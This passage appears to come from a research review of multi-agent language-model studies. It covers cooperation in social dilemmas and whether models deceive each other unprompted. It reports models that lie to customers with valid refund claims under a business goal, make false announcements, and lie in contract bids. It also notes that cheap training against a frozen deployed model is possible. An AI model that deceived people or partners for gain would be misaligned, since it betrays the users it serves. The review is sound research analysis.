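|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Cooperative agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against a greedy agent, the Advantage Alignment agent lost much less than the cooperative agent had. It also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. When Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new model against them to maximize its own reward, the new model learned to cooperate. A fixed partner can therefore avoid being exploited if its strategy punishes greed.

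Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split still ended in greedy play, which lowered the average in the first row. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. In those two runs, the models' language also deteriorated, and the models increasingly failed to follow the required format.

The method needs the partner's rewards only during training. A company that trains both agents has this information, but two competing companies might not share it. The method also failed with Olmo3, a model from another family. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The researchers had reused their Qwen settings without tuning them for Olmo3.

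### Does reward training always lead to defection?

Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) come to a different conclusion in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train sequence models, which choose their next action from a record of earlier events. The agents trained against a wide variety of partners and learned to cooperate without any built-in assumptions about how those partners learned.

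Playing with varied partners teaches an agent to work out whom it is facing and adjust its play during the game. This makes it open to extortion, since a partner can influence its behaviour by responding to what it does. When both agents are open to extortion, each tries to push the other towards cooperation, and they end up cooperating.

This suggests that the results from self-play depend on the choice of partners, but it doesn't contradict them. Piche and colleagues also trained models against stored earlier versions of themselves. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the models still became greedy in every run. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar for it to learn much about adapting. Nobody has shown whether more varied partners would make large language models cooperate in Trust-and-Split.

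In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) instead changed the reward by subtracting penalties for being exploitable, for harmful coordination and for making others worse off. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small Qwen model's payoff against its training partners rose from 1.64 to 2.38 points a round, and hostile opponents gained less from exploiting it. A Gemma model was no harder to exploit after training than before. The study reports no results for models trained on payoff alone, so it is unclear how much the penalties helped.

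Agents can stop helping each other at their own expense even when the reward is for the team. Malenfant automatically rewrote agents' prompts to raise the team's overall score in the moral hazard game. Team success for one model, Muse Spark 1.1, rose from 22 to 100 percent, while its rate of checking for danger fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The agents could avoid danger without checking because the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one in the training games. Team success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

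### When higher earners spread

Selection can change a population even if no individual model learns. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal numbers of each of their six models. At each step, models with higher payoffs became more common. The researchers ran the simulation for single-round games and for games with three kinds of support for cooperation. The figures are percentages of the possible gain from cooperating.

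| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

A mediator plays on behalf of any player that hands over its decision, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. For example, the rule might be to cooperate only if all the players have handed over their decisions. Under a contract, players pay one another depending on what they do. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

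In single-round games, selection removed the more cooperative models and everyone's payoff fell, while under the other arrangements it removed models that handled cooperation badly. Showing agents their new partners' past behavior was less effective. It achieved 32 percent of the possible gain, and only 23 percent when agents could also see how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.

Huynh and colleagues found that the outcome can also depend on whom the agents compare themselves with. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18 because it skips the last round, leaving the pool 2 units short. At 90 percent risk, the sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 units and each of the others 2. It does better than everyone else in its group, but it would have kept 20 units if it had contributed in the last round.

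Qwen3-235B often played this way. When one group made up the whole population, selection favoured Qwen, and groups reached the target in 47 percent of games at 90 percent risk, compared with 76 percent when models were picked at random. In a population of 30, mixed at random into groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share. In the larger population, a model that earns more than the rest of its group can still earn less than players in other groups who keep 20 units each. This result depended on which models were available, and it disappeared when payoff differences had only a weak effect on which models spread.

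Communication doesn't necessarily protect cooperative agents from this kind of selection. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* found that messages strengthened whatever tendency an agent already had. When everyone shared the benefits regardless of who contributed, the messages that helped agents cooperate also made them easier for free-riders to exploit.

### From small games to deployed agents

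Piche and colleagues' games have two players, simple rules and a reward every round. An agent that buys goods or shares computing power with others may have many partners, uncertain payoffs and the option of leaving. Larger models might also learn the value of reciprocity early enough to avoid learning to defect. None of these experiments trained a leading model on its own reward in a social dilemma, so they can't show how often deployed agents would learn to defect.

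Training large groups of models is already practical. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that all received the same collective reward. In separate tests, though, the model's cooperation didn't improve steadily and still depended on incentives and enforcement. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that developers should use such systems to train agents in games where interests partly conflict, which are now used mainly as tests. Piche and colleagues' results suggest that using ordinary self-play for this training could make the agents greedier.

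The experiments with frozen partners are more directly relevant to deployed models, because they don't depend on how the deployed model learned to cooperate. A deployed model often stays the same between updates, and anyone who can send it messages can train another model against it. The run against GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours on one GPU and cost roughly $300 in API fees.

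## Do language models deceive one another without being told to?

The small Qwen model in Trust-and-Split learned through reinforcement learning to misstate the rules of rock, paper, scissors. Most studies of deception between language models use prompts instead of such training. Researchers describe a situation, give the model something to gain, and compare what it says with what it knows or does.

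False statements are common in these studies, but they are good evidence of unprompted deception only if four conditions hold:

- The model knew the truth. Language models often say false things by mistake.
- It said something that conflicted with what it knew.
- It stood to gain if the listener believed it.
- Nobody told it to lie or gave it a role that calls for lying. Otherwise the model may just be following instructions.

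### Checking what the model knows

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test that checks the first condition before counting any lie. The tested model plays a customer-service agent, and a second model plays the customer. In one case, a shop owes a customer a refund to their card but would rather keep the money in-house.

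Before the model talks to the customer, the researchers show it the written policy and the customer's record and ask whether the customer is entitled to the refund. The model has no reason to deny the claim at this stage, and the researchers leave out any case it answers wrongly. The conversation then takes place under one of three prompts. The first creates no conflict of interest, the second gives the model a private business goal without mentioning lying, and the third tells it to deny the claim and invent an explanation. A judge model reads the conversation, and a lie counts only if the judge can quote the false claim word for word.

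The table shows how often five of the 18 models lied to customers with valid claims, as a percentage of the scored cases.

| Model | No conflict | Business goal only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 12.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 37.5 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 | 53.1 | 86.4 |

Across all 18 models, the average rate of lying was about 25 percent with only a business goal and 69 percent with an instruction to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when told to, but DeepSeek lied four times as often as Gemini when given only the business goal, a difference that a test relying on instructions to lie would have missed.

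The knowledge check covers only whether the customer has a valid claim, so an agent that invents a fee or a deadline might be mistaken rather than lying. For 15 models, the researchers recalculated the lying rate, counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed. The average rate with a business goal fell from 21.9 to 14.7 percent, still far above the rate without a conflict of interest, which was at most 2.1 percent for any model with reported results.

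The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. This had almost no effect on how often the agents lied, but a large effect on whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18 percent of the time with a suspicious customer and 58 percent with a trusting one. The agents had to infer the customer's attitude from its messages, so they may not have known when a lie was risky.

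### Taking away the benefit

One way to test whether a model lies for gain is to make the lie useless and see whether the model stops lying. Taylor and Bergen (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, a preregistered study (they published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data). In the basic version, a model chose move A or B and then sent a message in its own words to another player, who moved last. The model had access to its choice when it wrote the message, and a trial counted as deceptive if the message named the move it had not chosen.

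The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. Taylor and Bergen changed one thing at a time. They had the other player move before the message, set every payoff to zero, or reminded the model that lying is morally wrong. The table shows the number of deceptive trials out of 144.

| Model | Matching Pennies | Other player has already moved | All payoffs zero | Reminder about lying |
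|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 25 | 32 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first five models lied significantly less when the message came too late to matter and when there was nothing to win. This is good evidence for the third condition and is also what the intentional definition of deception requires. But Llama 3 70B still named the wrong move in 25 trials where the message couldn't affect the other player, so some of its other false messages were probably mistakes too.

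Most of these models were also more honest than self-interest would suggest. The players' interests in Matching Pennies are completely opposed, so a player who truthfully announces its move helps its opponent win. A sender who wanted to reveal nothing would name the wrong move about half the time. Llama 3 70B came close to that rate, but GPT-4 Turbo named the wrong move in only 16 percent of trials. An opponent who believed GPT-4 Turbo would usually have won, unless most of its other messages named no move.

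Taylor and Bergen suggest that better reasoning may bring more deception. Their evidence is weak because, across seven models, only one of three measures of how strongly deception responded to incentives correlated significantly with scores on a mathematics test. The newer models in KnownLieBench don't fit a simple version of this idea, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never lied, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lied in nearly half of the scored cases.

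### Plans, announcements and actions

When an agent announces one move and then makes another, it may have lied or changed its mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by asking agents for a private plan first. In each of ten rounds, five agents made a plan, announced a move publicly and then chose their actual move. They also rated their trust in one another, and these ratings appeared in their prompts in the next round. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games.

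One was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 points and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner earns 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each earns 2. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more points of enjoyment and pays only 6/5 = 1.2 points more, so switching pays whatever the others do. These are the results for groups made up of a single model:

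| Model | False announcements | Usual order | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |

Nearly all of GPT's and Llama's false announcements were premeditated, meaning the private plan already named a different move. But the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which exploited nobody. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and each earned exactly what it would have earned if they had all told the truth. They also hardly trusted one another, with an average rating of 1.2 out of 5, yet at least 90 percent of their announcements were false in every round, so persistent lying is not evidence that lying benefits the liar.

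All of Claude's announcements were false in the first round, but only 6 percent were false in the second. The agents kept ordering the expensive dish but now usually announced that they would. In a game where agents could contribute to a shared pool, both GPT and Claude also became mostly truthful. By the last round, GPT agents earned 5.03 points each, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Claude agents earned 6.07.

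Rates of false announcements varied greatly between games. Claude made none in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, which made it pointless to mislead others about one's own effort. In a game where one player had to volunteer for the benefit of the rest, 62 percent of Claude's announcements were false.

Some agents did gain when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. When one Llama agent dined with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other models don't. But in all-Llama groups, the agents also ordered the cheap dish after everyone had announced the expensive one, so they may have ordered it regardless of the announcements. Shi and colleagues didn't run the game without announcements, which could have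 settled this. Llama agents also earned more than the others in one arrangement, where two Llama agents earned 4.38 points each and three GPT agents earned 1.53 each.

The prompt may have encouraged false announcements too. It told agents to maximise their outcome and asked separately what they planned to do and what they would say in public. Although it did not tell them to lie, this suggested that the plan and the announcement could differ. The prompt also showed each agent its own plan again before the final choice, which made it easy to stick to that plan.

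### Permission to lie

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested the fourth condition by giving some agents explicit permission to lie. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, could attack their neighbours, and lost the game if they used up a shared natural resource. Each agent declared whom it would attack in the next turn, if anyone. Without permission to lie, 44 percent of declarations didn't match what the agent did next, compared with 65 percent with permission.

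The 44 percent figure overstates how often the agents lied, because any mismatch between an agent's declaration and its next move counted as a lie. An agent might have changed its plan because its chosen target had built a larger army or another neighbour had become an easier target, and it would still have counted as a liar. The researchers didn't record the agents' private plans, so nobody can tell how many mismatches were intentional. Changes of plan are less likely to explain why mismatches increased when the agents were permitted to lie, but that increase shows only that the model lied more when told it could.

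Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked, doing so in roughly 0.4 to 2 percent of declarations. Empty threats and attacks on a different neighbour were much more common. An empty threat might deter a rival, but Bhandary and colleagues didn't measure whether false declarations helped the agents that made them. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, promises of peace became more reliable, but the overall rate of mismatches between declarations and actions hardly changed.

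### Does deception win when agents evolve?

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let bidding agents learn from experience. Two agents competed for a contract, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based only on what they said. In one scenario, the client needed a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder could honestly promise both. One could do it for $3,500 but needed 21 days, and the other needed only ten days but would charge $6,500.

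Agents without explicit permission to lie made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before they had learned anything from experience. A separate copy of GPT-4o identified false claims by comparing each agent's statements with the true costs and abilities listed in that agent's prompt. Since the agents had this information, ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the false claims.

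One bidder then reviewed a session, worked out why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. For GPT-5 without permission to lie, the win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent. Reflection didn't create the lying, since 94 percent of sessions already included a false claim. That share rose only to 98 percent, and the average number of false claims rose from 3.5 to 3.9. The revised bids may have won more often because their lies were more convincing, as Ying and colleagues believe, or because the bids were better in other ways.

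The win rates are also hard to interpret. With two bidders and one contract, the rates should add up to 100 percent. But in the single-message contests that provide the "before" figures, Qwen won 8 percent as the first bidder and 4 percent as the second, and the study doesn't explain the shortfall.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In evolutionary game theory, this means that once nearly everyone uses the strategy, a few invaders using a different one can't spread. Let E(X, Y) be the average payoff to strategy X against strategy Y. Lying (L) is stable against honesty (H) if

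E(L, L) > E(H, L), or E(L, L) = E(H, L) and E(L, H) > E(H, H)

Suppose the only payoff is winning the contract, which is worth 1. Two equally able liars each win half the time, so E(L, L) = 0.5. Lying is then stable if an honest bidder wins less than half of its contests against liars. To test this, researchers would introduce a few honest bidders into a population of liars and see whether they spread. They would also introduce a few liars into an honest population and see whether the liars spread.

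Ying and colleagues did not test the claim of evolutionary stability. Only one bidder revised its strategy, and only once. The study had no population in which successful strategies could become more common, and no invaders of either kind. The result would also depend on the client, which in this study couldn't check a claim or remember who had lied. If it could, honest bidders might win more than half of their contests against liars, and lying would no longer be stable.

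The study comes closest to such a test when it compares bidders encouraged to become more deceptive with bidders told not to lie. In nine new scenarios, deceptive versions of Gemini and Qwen won every contract, while the "honest" version of Qwen won 67 percent. But the original instructions allowed these bidders to lie, and even the "honest" ones made false claims in about 40 percent of their turns, so neither group was truthful.

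### When the role calls for deception

Among Us is a game in which hidden impostors try to kill the other players without being found out. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with copies of Llama 3.2. An impostor that tells the truth about its role will probably lose, so its lies fail the fourth condition even if the prompt never mentions lying. The games can show how a model deceives when it has to, but not whether it would choose to deceive in another setting.

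Of the utterances Milkowski and Weninger counted as deceptive, they classified 91.2 percent as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and only 2.2 percent as outright falsehood. They suggest that safety training discourages plain lies but not vagueness. However, a weak player with little to say might also sound vague, and neither kind of deception was reliably linked to winning. They also found more equivocation in games where more players were voted out, but those games had more meetings, which gave players more opportunities to speak.

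### Advisers that reveal more than expected

The adviser benchmark seems to show the opposite problem. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the sender's bias should limit it to vague messages. But across more than 39,000 messages, the models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as they would in the most informative equilibrium.

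At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their reports were within 0.002 of the true state plus the bias, and it made little difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoff. These reports satisfy the first, second and fourth conditions, since the model knows the state and reports a different number without being told to. Whether they satisfy the third depends on the listener. A listener who believes the number does what the sender wants, but one who knows the bias can subtract it and learn the true state.

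The benchmark's receiver learned from the logged messages how each model's reports related to the state, so exaggerating brought no benefit. Being vague wouldn't have helped either. At a bias of 0.12, a sender that reveals the exact state to this receiver has an average loss of 0.12² = 0.0144. If the sender said only whether the state was above or below 0.26, as in the best equilibrium, its loss would rise to about 0.050, because the receiver would also have to guess where in that range the state lay. A purely selfish sender would therefore reveal the state too.

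Some models could have been strategically vague. When the prompt gave the number of ranges in the best equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84 to 99 percent of messages, whereas the older models almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the newer models have the ability but don't use it unprompted. They acknowledge that their test can't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

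### Reflection and reinforcement learning

Apart from some follow-up tests in KnownLieBench, none of these studies trained a model. The agents were self-interested only because their prompts gave them a payoff to maximise or a contest to win. Shi and colleagues' agents adapted to one another only through the record of earlier rounds in their prompts. In *Evolving Deception*, the agent changed its written instructions but not the model's weights.

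The difference matters because anyone can read a strategy written in a prompt, and deleting the prompt removes it. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and the change can carry over to new situations without leaving a visible record. All these models had also been trained extensively before release, which may have made them more or less willing to lie. Experiments that only change the prompt can't separate the effects of that training from those of the situation.

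The follow-up tests did change a model's weights. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B produce customer-service conversations, scored them, and trained the model further on the best ones, a method that uses a reward but is simpler than full reinforcement learning. They also tried optimising the model online, as it produced new conversations. Training that favoured honesty significantly reduced lying, while training that favoured the company didn't significantly increase it. When the researchers graded conversations on deception itself, the model didn't lie more often under a business goal, but the few lies it told without a business goal became more successful.

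Training against a fixed model doesn't always produce more lying. In KnownLieBench, the customer became more suspicious after catching a lie, but the model playing the customer stayed fixed. Rewarding a small model for serving the company didn't make it lie more. In Trust-and-Split, where the partner was also fixed, rewarding another small model for winning coins led it to misstate the rules.
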